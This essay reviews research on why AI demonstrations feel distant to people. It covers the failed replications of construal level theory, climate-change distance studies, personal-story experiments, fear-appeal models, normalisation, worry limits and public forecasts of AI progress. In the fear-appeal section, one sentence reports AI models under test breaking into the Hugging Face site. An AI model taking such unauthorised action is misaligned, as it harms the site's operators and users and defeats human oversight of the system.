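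The Fox News poll, in which views of AI became less negative as the questions approached the voter's own life, fits the hygienist's pattern. It is poor evidence for the theory, though, because people know far more about their own lives. The hygienist can list the parts of her own job that software can't do, but not the parts of an accountant's, so she would think more concretely about her own work even if distance itself had no effect. Only experiments that hold the information constant can separate these explanations.

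### What happened when others repeated the experiments

For years the evidence looked strong. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, pooled the existing experiments and reported that the effects held up across time, researchers and settings. According to Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, the pool held 125 studies of distance and abstraction, and the estimated effect of temporal distance was about d = 0.5. This means the two groups' averages differed by about half a standard deviation, which counts as a medium-sized effect.

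The pooled average may be too high because journals prefer studies that find an effect, a problem its compilers partly recognised. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data using statistical methods that estimate and correct for this bias, and found that the effect of distance on abstraction was near zero. They also found many more positive results in the literature than expected, given the studies' low chance of detecting a real effect. However, these corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, and Sánchez and colleagues warn that small changes in those assumptions can greatly change the result.

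*Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a Replication Index blog post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, examined 3,970 test results from 200 articles on the theory and estimated that up to 31 percent of the significant ones could be false. Not all of those results tested the theory itself. New data were a better way to settle the matter, and Schimmack predicted that a planned international replication might be large enough to find a statistically significant effect, but that the true effect would be below d = 0.2.

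That project was the Construal Level International Multilab Replication. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) reports its results from 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. Each participant took one of four experiments, all of which used the choice between "how" and "why" descriptions. The first repeated the 1998 study of tomorrow and next year. The second repeated a 2006 study in which students imagined living in an apartment 3 miles or 3,000 miles away. Nobody had published a suitable original for the other two dimensions, so the researchers built new experiments on the same pattern. One asked people to imagine the actions of someone like or unlike themselves. The other involved helping a friend with a house move that had either a 95 or a 5 percent chance of happening.

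| Kind of distance | Effect on abstraction, original study | Effect on abstraction, replication | Difference in rated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Social | – | −0.27 | 1.58 |
| Likelihood | – | 0.03 | 1.98 |

All the figures are values of d. Only time had an effect in the predicted direction that was distinguishable from zero, and it was tiny. Out of 19 choices, people who imagined next year picked 9.41 abstract descriptions on average, and people who imagined tomorrow picked 9.09. With an effect of 0.92, a random person from the "next year" group would give more abstract answers than a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 74 times in 100. With an effect of 0.08, it would be about 52 times, and if there were no effect, it would be 50.

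The result for social distance was the opposite of what the theory predicts because the abstract descriptions also sounded nicer, and people described someone like themselves more kindly. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how pleasant each description sounded, the effect fell to 0.006.

*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a SIPS conference presentation, describes a separate team's attempt to replicate 20 published studies with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Nineteen of the replications failed. The team chose the studies at random, which guards against the suspicion that the big project picked unrepresentative ones.

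### The defenders' replies

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply to Calderon and colleagues, argues that the method was at fault. According to the reply, many participants weren't paying attention, some weren't reading in their native language, translations altered the materials, and the instructions meant to create distance were weak or confusing.

Some of this can be checked with the project's data. About 17 percent of participants failed a question about what they had been asked to imagine, but excluding them left the estimate for time at 0.08. Results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance, and neither country nor language made a detectable difference, so it seems unlikely that bad translations hid a real effect.

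The complaint about the distance ratings is fairer. Participants rated a phrase from an experiment they hadn't taken part in, so the ratings show that "next year" sounds further away than "tomorrow", but not that anyone felt that difference while choosing between descriptions of locking a door. Even so, laboratories whose participants rated the difference in distance as larger didn't find larger effects on abstraction.

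The defenders' best evidence is the experiment by Sánchez and colleagues, who registered their analysis plan in advance and tried harder to make the distance felt. Students at the University of California, Davis, identified the date one day or one year ahead and spent a full minute imagining their lives on that date. Among the 485 students included in the analysis, those who imagined the distant date chose 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25 and the others 12.60 (d = 0.28). The published reply also reports a new study and a reanalysis of the project's data that both find an effect of time. However, Sánchez and colleagues list an unpublished 2009 experiment with 897 participants in which the effect was in the opposite direction. A small effect of time is plausible when people immerse themselves in the imagined date, but it would be less than a third of the size reported in 1998 and would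 not be evidence about place, people or likelihood.

The replication project also used only one measure, the choice between "how" and "why", which doesn't capture everything Trope and Liberman mean by abstraction. Sorting tents and marshmallows, for example, is a different task. Calderon and colleagues accept this limit, but of the five measures they had tried on computers, only this one worked properly when they told people outright to think abstractly or concretely. It then moved by 1.42, so it could have detected a large effect of distance. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary, recommends that psychologists revise theories as evidence accumulates instead of sorting them into successes and failures. That is reasonable advice for the theory's developers, but anyone using the theory to predict reactions to AI needs to know the size of the effect, which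 is probably small or nil.

### What can still be used

Whether people feel that some risks are far away is a separate question from whether distance works by making thought abstract. The Polish respondents rated AI as a little riskier for the average person in the world than for themselves, which is evidence that people see some risks as distant, even if construal level theory is wrong about why that matters. A lack of concrete detail also need not come from distance. A hygienist who has no concrete picture of AI in her clinic may be unmoved because nobody has told her what would change, however near in time or place the change is. She would need information, which a message designed to make AI feel closer might not contain.

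The predictions about benchmark records, videos and trials depend on the second claim, so they are now weak guesses. If people remember only the gist of a benchmark record, a simpler explanation is that the news gave them little more. The four dimensions can still serve as a list of questions to ask about a demonstration. It is less settled whether they affect one another, because none of the project's four experiments tested that. Whether making a threat feel nearer raises concern is a separate question, which climate researchers have tested most.

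The four questions also overlap with the later steps from feat to personal stake, such as whether the system will reach a person's own work and how soon, so "it feels distant" is ambiguous. Of the four differences in rated distance, the largest was between a 5 percent chance and a 95 percent chance, and unlikely events ought to feel remote. A worker who says that losing her job to AI feels far away may be describing a feeling that interferes with her judgment, or she may think that it probably won't happen. Researchers can separate the two by asking for her estimate of the probability as well as her sense of distance.

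## Does making a risk feel closer change what people think and do?

Climate researchers, who have studied this question longer than anyone working on AI, found that people who see climate change as close worry about it more. But messages meant to make it feel closer have mostly failed to increase support for climate policy. In newer experiments on other topics, people wrote stories about their own lives under a threat, which made the threat feel closer. Their policy views changed a lot on one topic and only a little on another.

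### Distance and concern in Britain

*The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) measured all four kinds of distance through interviews with 1,822 people across Great Britain in early 2010. Respondents said how far they agreed that climate change was likely to affect their local area, that it would have a big impact on "people like me", and that it would mostly affect developing countries or places far away. They also said when they thought Britain would start to feel the effects, and answered four questions about doubt, such as whether climate change was really happening and whether its seriousness was exaggerated.

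Many of them saw climate change as fairly close. About 53 percent expected it to affect their local area, and 41 percent thought Britain was already feeling the effects. Forty-five percent expected it to have a big impact on people like themselves, and 32 percent did not. Forty-six percent also thought it would mostly affect developing countries, which is compatible with expecting effects in Britain, since a threat can be serious at home and worse elsewhere.

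Spence and colleagues then calculated how strongly each belief was associated with concern about climate change and with readiness to cut energy use greatly because of it. The figures below are standardised coefficients. Each gives the difference in concern or readiness, in standard deviations, associated with holding a belief one standard deviation more strongly when the other beliefs stay the same.

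| Belief | Concern | Readiness to cut energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is doubtful | −0.35 | −0.18 |
| It won't have a big impact on people like me | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| It won't affect my local area | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Britain won't feel the effects for a long time | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| It will mostly affect developing countries | 0.03 (could be chance) | 0.08 |
| It will mostly affect places far away | 0.01 (could be chance) | 0.00 (could be chance) |

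Doubt about whether climate change is happening had the strongest link with concern, which is almost self-evident because people who doubt it have little reason to worry. Among the other beliefs, those about the impact on "people like me" had the strongest link. Together, the six beliefs explained 54 percent of the variation in concern but only 18 percent of the variation in readiness to cut energy use.

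People who thought developing countries would suffer most were slightly more willing to use less energy, the opposite of what campaigners trying to make the risk feel closer would expect. Spence and colleagues suggest, following construal level theory, that thinking about distant victims helps people act on their core values. A simpler explanation is that some people want to protect those who are worse off.

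The survey's concern score combined questions about climate change in general, its effects on the respondent and its effects on society, so it doesn't separate concern for oneself from concern for society. Everyone answered at one point in time, so the direction of cause is unknown. Someone already worried about climate change may be quicker to notice a warm winter and conclude that climate change has reached her town. The survey also asked whether people were prepared to use less energy, and saying so is much easier than doing it.

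### Harm to me and harm to others

Americans still expect global warming to harm others more than themselves. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, reports the latest figures, from a survey of 1,068 adults in April 2026. Forty-five percent expected global warming to harm them personally by at least a moderate amount, compared with 49 percent for their family, 51 percent for their community, 58 percent for people in the United States, 62 percent for people in developing countries and 68 percent for future generations.

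The gap between oneself and people in the United States is 13 points, not far from the nine-point gap that Gottfried and colleagues found with matched questions about AI's negative effects. The 23-point gap between oneself and future generations isn't necessarily a mistake, because the planet is still warming and today's adults won't live to see all the effects.

The gap between the harm people expect for themselves and for future generations is wider for severe harm. In a March 2026 poll of 1,000 American adults, reported in Verasight's *Half of Americans expect personal harm from climate change* (2026), 18 percent expected climate change to harm them a great deal and 33 percent a moderate amount. For future generations, the figures were 46 percent and 19 percent, according to Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans say climate change will harm future generations* (2026). The gap is 14 points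 if moderate harm is included and 28 points if only a great deal of harm counts. A survey that asks only whether people expect any harm can therefore miss much of the difference between what they expect for themselves and for others.

Magnus Bergquist and two colleagues pooled 83 studies of this kind, with more than 70,000 participants in 17 countries, in a *Nature Sustainability* paper. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others*, 65 percent of participants rated their own risk from climate change as lower than other people's. On average, participants did so in 81 of the 83 studies, which covered extreme weather and climate risks in general. The gap was largest when people compared themselves with a vague group, such as their fellow citizens or humanity, and larger in countries where the climate risk is lower. In the Polish survey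 on AI, the gap was also larger with vaguer comparisons.

Bergquist says in the university's announcement that the studies didn't measure anyone's actual risk and can't show whether individuals are too optimistic. That is safer than the announcement's claim that climate risks are "systematically underestimated", because most people can be at below-average risk when a danger falls mainly on a few, as with job losses. A Swede who thinks climate change threatens her less than it threatens humanity as a whole is probably right.

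The two exceptions were studies of farmers in China and South Korea whom climate change had already hit. The Gothenburg researchers conclude that direct experience makes people's judgments more realistic. But these farmers may instead face more danger than most people and know it, in which case they had no gap to correct. Two studies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Does climate change feel far away at all?

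Anne van Valkengoed and her colleagues at the University of Groningen argue that campaigners have overestimated how distant climate change seems to people. Their 2023 review covered opinion polls, surveys that linked perceived distance to action, and experiments. Reynolds (2024), in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?*, reports that 12 of the review's 27 international polls showed a consistent majority who thought climate change was already happening or would begin within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. In one poll, 82 percent of Europeans, 76 percent of Americans and 98 percent of Chinese respondents said that climate change was affecting their everyday lives. Other polls gave much lower figures, including a British one in which only 21 percent thought it had already affected them significantly.

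The Groningen and Gothenburg results can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The Groningen team asked whether people think the threat has arrived, and the Gothenburg team asked whether people think it threatens others more than themselves. Someone who puts her own risk at 60 out of 100 and other people's at 75 sees the threat as close and also sees herself as safer than others.

Fewer people may feel personally at risk from AI than from climate change. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 30 percent of American workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, while around half of American adults expect at least moderate personal harm from climate change. The comparison is rough, because losing a job to AI is more specific and usually more serious than "moderate" harm from climate change. But it suggests that there is more room to make AI feel closer than there is for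 climate change.

The review also found little support for the idea that distance stops people from acting. *Most people feel 'psychologically close' to climate change, find researchers* (2023), a summary from the review's publisher, reports that only nine of 26 studies found the expected link between closeness and climate action, and that 25 of 30 experiments failed to show that reducing distance increased action. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and some experiments may have been too small to detect an effect. Still, if making climate change feel closer worked well, more than five of the 30 experiments should have shown it.

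Van Valkengoed told the climate magazine Grist that the belief that the public sees climate change as distant could explain why people underestimate how much others care about it. That could discourage them from organising. The same may apply to AI, where someone who thinks nobody else feels a personal stake has less reason to raise the subject.

### Trying to bring climate change closer

In most of the experiments, researchers gave some people a text about the effects of climate change nearby and others a text about effects far away, then compared their views. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *"Proximising" Climate Change Reconsidered*, knew of only four earlier tests. One team described climate trends in either the readers' own region or the whole country, and support for climate policy was the same in both groups. Another showed British people maps and photographs of flooding in either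 Britain or continental Europe, and their attitudes to cutting emissions didn't differ. An experiment that compared local, global and no information also found no difference.

Only one of the four had a more encouraging result. Posters about local dangers, such as forest fires, increased people's engagement compared with no poster, while a poster about distant sea-level rise did not. The researchers didn't compare the local and distant posters directly, and the posters also showed different kinds of danger, so people may find forest fires more gripping than rising seas regardless of distance.

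Brügger and colleagues ran their own experiment with 80 psychology students. Half read a text that mentioned the UK three times, and half read a text with phrases such as "across the globe" in the same places. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for policies to cut emissions was 3.58 in the UK group and 3.54 in the global group. The students' own intentions to help averaged 3.43 in both groups. But an experiment with 80 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so this one couldn't rule out a modest effect.

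It is also doubtful that the text made climate change feel closer. Students sorted 30 effects of climate change, such as famine, into groups, much as Liberman's students had sorted tents and marshmallows. Those who read about the UK made 4.29 groups on average and the others made 4.42. The difference could be chance, and construal level theory predicts the opposite. For their next experiment, the researchers wrote texts that mentioned nearby or distant places more than 20 times. In a trial run, 89 students rated climate change as about equally close after either text, perhaps because they already knew that it would affect Britain.

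Brügger and colleagues expected distance to change the reasons behind people's judgments more than the judgments themselves. Students who read about the UK saw more risk if they were more frightened, while among students who read about the world, fear made no difference but sceptical students saw less risk. The finding is shaky, partly because the first group rated risks where they lived and the second rated risks in much of the world. In the next experiment, the researchers tried to create fear with a dramatic video, but the expected pattern appeared only when they used the fear that people reported.

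Other researchers did make a place feel closer. In *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?* (Schuldt, Rickard and Yang, 2018), participants who were led to see the Maldives as nearer described the effects of climate change there more concretely, but they were no more supportive of climate policy. In *Taking climate change here and now* (2018), an experiment with 1,086 adults, a nearby and familiar example narrowed the ideological gap in how people saw climate change. But people's worldview and environmental values still influenced their support for policy, whichever example they read.

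The "mixed" results in the reviews include both studies that failed to make a threat feel closer and studies that did so without changing policy views. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, examined 84 studies, 51 of them experiments. They cite experiments in which reducing distance increased support for climate action, one in which support fell, and one in which it didn't change. They also found that attempts to reduce distance often failed, and that some survey questions measure distance badly. For example, someone who thinks climate change affects her home and faraway places equally would disagree that its effects are "mostly" close to home, so a researcher would record her as feeling distant.

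Part of the trouble may be that people's views sometimes cause the feeling of distance, rather than the reverse. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues point out in *Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing* that people who feel distant from climate change often doubt that it exists, and that saying "it won't affect me" may be a mild form of denial. Others may keep a threat at a distance to protect themselves. In interviews that Keller and colleagues reviewed, some people did this consciously because the consequences felt overwhelming. Such people have a motive to reject the information in a leaflet about local floods, and Wang and colleagues warn that it could push some of them further into denial.

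They also see a problem with how long the effect lasts. A person can think of the same issue in abstract terms one moment and in concrete terms the next, so a text that changes her focus for ten minutes may leave her beliefs as they were. This is a particular worry for capability demonstrations. AI may feel very close during an afternoon with an impressive system, but by the following week the person may again think of it as something that happens to other people.

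### Writing oneself into the risk

A text about Britain is mostly about people other than the reader. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a more personal approach, a system that asks people about their circumstances and uses the answers to write the opening of a story in which a threat disrupts their own lives. They then continue the story, and when they pause, an AI model suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore. The researchers told the model not to attribute thoughts or feelings to the writer, because early users had objected when it did.

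Two experiments tested the system, one with 1,007 people on cuts to American science funding and one with 894 people on the security of satellites. In each, a random third spent six or seven minutes using the system to write a story in which the issue affected them. In the first experiment, they wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut money for training, and in the second, about a cyberattack that disrupted their day. Another third read an expert's story on the same issue, and the rest used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Comparison with the expert's story shows whether writing about oneself does more than ordinary persuasion, and comparison with the irrelevant story shows whether the effect comes merely from an enjoyable writing exercise.

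| Effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations | Felt closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite security, compared with the expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

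The system made both threats feel closer, by almost the same amount. An effect of 0.36 means that, about 60 times in 100, a random person who wrote a story would feel closer to the issue than a random person who read the expert's story. The increase came mostly from people at the bottom of the scale, so fewer people thought the issue had very little to do with them. The system worked as well on people who disliked AI as on people who liked it.

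Attitudes changed much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people's views on satellite security were less settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology predicted people's views on it better. Familiarity also mattered within the science experiment. The personal story improved attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story among people who knew little about science funding, but the difference was almost exactly zero among everyone else.

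The two experiments also measured attitudes differently. For science funding, the researchers asked participants how much American science had benefited them personally in the past decade, and what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. The first question isn't really about policy, and someone who has just imagined waiting 14 months for a doctor may not feel that science has done much for her. For satellites, seven questions covered the issue's importance, spending, and willingness to vote against politicians who would cut it. Better questions could account for part of the larger effect in the satellite experiment, although the researchers ruled out several other explanations, such as people already being near the top of the scale.

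Personal detail also had drawbacks. Some participants said the 14-month wait made the story work, while others said it made the story unbelievable. One person called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Others became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy, thinking about how to get an appointment rather than who funds the training of doctors.

Nobody knows how long these effects last, because the researchers measured everything right after the writing. They also relied on what people said and didn't observe behavior. Because they didn't randomly assign closeness itself, the data are consistent with closeness changing attitudes but don't prove it did. The story might instead have changed attitudes directly, for instance by teaching people how many card payments depend on satellites. Over a third of the comments about what worked in the satellite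 experiment mentioned such hidden dependencies.

That result may be the most useful one for AI. A story about an ordinary working day could give the dental hygienist the concrete picture of AI in her clinic that her nephew's demonstration left out. Her views on AI in dentistry are probably less settled than her views on AI in general, and so probably easier to change. This is a guess based on an experiment about satellites. A vivid story could also just as easily persuade her of a danger that doesn't exist.

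### Why people can feel close to a risk and still not back a policy

People can feel threatened by a risk without knowing which policy would help. In *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that support for climate policies depended mainly on three beliefs: whether the policy would cut emissions, how it would affect poorer households, and what it would cost their own household. A message about nearby floods doesn't directly affect any of these beliefs.

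Suppose, with invented numbers, that a personal story doubles the hygienist's estimate of the chance that AI will cost her $20,000 in earnings, from 5 to 10 percent. Her expected loss rises from $1,000 to $2,000. If she thinks a proposed law would remove a tenth of the danger, the law is worth $100 to her before the story and $200 after it. If the law would cost her $300 in higher prices, she opposes it either way. The story changes her mind only if the cost falls between $100 and $200. But if someone convinces her that the law would remove half the danger, it is worth $500 to her even without the story.

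She might also support the law without feeling threatened, because she cares about people who are. Reynolds reports that some studies in the Groningen review found strong support for climate policy among people who expected serious consequences for society but weak ones for themselves. The British respondents who worried about developing countries fit this pattern too. Concern for others could also explain why Americans want to slow the development of AI even though fewer than one in three workers fear for their own jobs.

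## What else keeps a demonstration from feeling personal?

A demonstration can feel close to people and still seem to have little to do with them. Other explanations concern how people hear about AI, whether they can do anything about it, how quickly they get used to it, what else they worry about, and how fast they expect it to improve. The idea that people have only a limited amount of worry has done badly in later tests, but the other explanations have some support, mostly from research on other dangers.

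### News changes views of society more than views of oneself

In 1984, Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook tried to explain why studies disagreed about whether news reports change people's sense of risk. They proposed that media reports change how common or serious people think a problem is in society but have little effect on how people judge their own risk. Their three studies supported this "impersonal impact hypothesis." On this view, people rely more on direct experience when they judge their own risk.

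People can also learn from what happens to those around them. Tyler (1984), writing about crime, distinguished between hearing about other people's experiences from friends, family and neighbours and hearing about them through the media. Some Americans already hear about AI's effects from people they know. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27 percent of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios adds that research suggests the real share of job losses is smaller, but even a small share could produce a figure like this. If each person knows 50 workers, and one worker in 160 has lost a job to AI, about 27 percent of people will know at least one of them.

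Direct experience can also be falsely reassuring, because it teaches people little about rare events. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) describes an experiment in which people chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, nine cards in ten paid $10 and the rest paid nothing. When people saw the odds in a chart, 72 percent preferred the sure $9. When they learned the odds only by drawing cards, 24 percent did. Someone who draws ten cards has a 35 percent chance of never drawing one that pays nothing. Similarly, a year of using a chatbot without trouble is good evidence about ordinary days but tells people almost nothing about a catastrophe that would happen once.

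A live demonstration is partly direct experience and partly news. The dental hygienist saw the booking software work for herself, but it has not yet affected her. Suppose the local news then reports that a clinic two streets away has bought an AI system. The story is recent, local and about people like her, so she should feel more at risk if distance is what matters. But if Tyler and Cook are right, she will mostly conclude that AI is spreading, and her own risk will start to feel real when a friend at that clinic loses hours.

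### Fear with nothing to do about it

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain how people respond to frightening messages. They first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems small, they ignore it. If it seems large, they judge whether any response would work and whether they could carry it out. Those who think they can deal with the danger try to do so, while the rest try to manage their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the messenger. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and some people dismissed the incident as marketing. Fear could be one reason, though plain scepticism could be another.

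Witte and colleagues developed a questionnaire that subtracts a person's threat score from their efficacy score. Suppose, with invented numbers on a scale from 1 to 5, that the hygienist scores 2 for threat and 3 for efficacy, a difference of +1. An impressive demonstration raises her threat score to 4 without giving her anything to do, so the difference falls to −1, and she changes the subject at the next Sunday lunch. If she had also heard that her professional association was drafting rules for AI in clinics and wanted members' help, her efficacy score might have risen to 5, keeping the difference at +1. Under Witte's model, then, a more impressive demonstration can make someone say she is less concerned, whereas feeling closer to AI shouldn't have that effect by itself.

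Many people seem unsure what they could do about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe focus groups in which people cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. According to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 79 percent of Americans worry that the government has no plan for the displacement of entire industries.

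People respond more firmly when there is something specific to oppose. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 72 percent of adults opposed building an AI data centre in their community. People can object to a proposed building through the planning process or write to officials. But the building would also be nearby and might raise their electricity bills, so feeling able to influence the outcome is only one possible reason for their opposition.

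Research on fear only partly supports Witte's model. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles on frightening messages. The messages worked better when they told people what to do, as Witte would expect, but the team found no circumstances in which they backfired. A frightening demonstration may therefore do less good if it offers no remedy, but without driving people into denial. Weber also notes that people dread a hazard more when they feel they have no control over it. Someone who feels helpless about AI might then rate her personal stakes as high and still do nothing.

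Acting on a risk can also reduce concern too early. Weber calls this the single action bias. People who are worried about a risk tend to take one step against it and then stop, probably because that step relieves the worry. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming changed how they grew crops, changed how they sold them, or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. In a later study, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to buy crop insurance (−0.47), though storage may have reduced their need for both. If the bias is real, a worker who takes a weekend course on AI after an alarming demonstration may stop worrying without being much safer.

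### Getting used to it

Normalisation happens when repeated exposure makes something striking seem ordinary. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured it in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted each county's weekly posts about weather and compared the counts with that county's temperatures since 1981.

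People commented more on temperatures that were unusual for the place and season, but this effect faded when the same conditions kept returning. After more than five years in a row, unusual cold drew no extra comment. Unusual heat seemed to become unremarkable even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues concluded that people base their idea of normal weather on the weather of two to eight years earlier.

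People may have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying heaters. To check this, the researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Mood was worse in extreme temperatures, and it was still worse after five to ten years of them, even though people had stopped commenting.

People can miss a large change when their idea of normal shifts along with it. If something changes by r each year and people compare it with how it was L years ago, they always notice a change of r × L. If the climate warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare it with five years earlier, they notice 0.25°C of warming, even after eighty years, when the total is 4°C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimates to a climate projection with very high emissions and found that, on average, 26 percent of years this century would seem cooler than normal.

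AI progress could become less noticeable in the same way if people compare each new system with last year's, because they would notice only one year of progress at a time. However, a new AI system may do something no system had done before, whereas one cold week is much like the last. If progress speeds up, the yearly change that people notice also grows.

Polls suggest that Americans have not yet got used to the pace of AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Seven months later, 64 percent thought it was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). These answers are about AI as a whole, so the same people may still be bored by the latest video. Boredom wouldn't mean they felt safe, just as silence about the cold didn't mean people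 were comfortable. Similarly, Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the Twitter study doesn't show that losing interest changes what people believe about climate change. People form those beliefs from many sources, including their politics.

Daily users of AI are a good test of whether distance or normalisation matters more. If distance matters more, a new demonstration should feel personal to them, but if normalisation does, they should be the hardest to impress because they have seen the most. Makridis's finding that frequent users are more likely than occasional ones to fear for their jobs doesn't settle this, because someone can be unimpressed by a demonstration and still expect to lose her job. Normalisation also implies that a large advance after a quiet year should strike people more than the same advance spread over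 twelve monthly steps.

### Is there only so much worry to go round?

According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, concern about one threat displaces concern about others. Weber supported it with an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated their worry about politics, weather, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10, then rated it again in a scenario that added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. Worry about weather rose and worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed. Farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the weather. This is limited evidence for a general claim, and worry about politics might have fallen only because the forecast gave farmers something more urgent to think about during the exercise.

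The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger test. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes a study by Smirnov and Hsieh of Twitter posts about climate change from 2019 to 2021. As COVID-19 cases and deaths increased, the posts became less negative and expressed less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh took this as support for the hypothesis.

Concern changed little, however, when surveys asked people about it directly. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues questioned the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. The exception was its seriousness for "you and your family", which fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the share of British Twitter posts containing the word "climate"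 fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 percent. The researchers acknowledge that protests and Australian wildfires between the two surveys may have raised concern about climate change and hidden some loss.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China, where people paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

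An experiment on AI also counts against the hypothesis. According to the 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about AI threatening humanity's existence made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

A poll for The Argument, an online magazine, seems to suggest that other problems crowd out AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. About 2 percent thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, so about two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI that highly did so for some other reason.

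But a question that allows only two answers makes people leave out issues they may still worry about. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, reported by EconoTimes, people could name more issues, and 35 percent of adults included AI among the most important to their vote. The economy came first, at 85 percent. The two polls also differ in timing and in whom they asked, but the limit on answers probably explains much of the difference between 6 and 35 percent.

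The voters who fear extinction may also rank AI low because they think extinction will happen long after they are dead, or because they see no candidate who would prevent it. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls understated how much voters would punish the Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Blue Rose Research found that voters see AI and the rising cost of living as one threat, so some who answer "the economy" may partly mean AI. Gizmodo reported in 2026 that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in one poll but had risen in importance more than any other.

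If people's attention is limited but their concern is not, they should discuss a demonstration less during a war or an election, but their existing concern about AI shouldn't fall. Other news that week would then matter as much as how close the feat felt, and a quiet response on social media wouldn't mean that people aren't worried.

### Expecting slow progress

People may also feel safe because they expect the change to come later than it will. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, they forecast the results of a test by the research organisation METR, which gives AI systems software tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes skilled people. They predicted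 the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, and the year in which that length would reach eight hours.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Time for each doubling after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | About 8 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | About 3 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | Under 2 years |

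The last column is calculated from the other two. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes 1.4 doublings, which over the eleven years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2037 is one doubling every 7.8 years. The public's forecast for 2026 implied much faster progress. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began, so a forecast of 3 hours implied one doubling in about eight months. The public seems to have expected progress to continue and then nearly stop. However, the figures are medians from two questions, and few individuals may have held exactly that view.

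AI passed the public's forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. On 8 May, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, just over the public's figure and a little short of the other two groups' figures. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so even 2028 may be too late a forecast for the eight-hour milestone.

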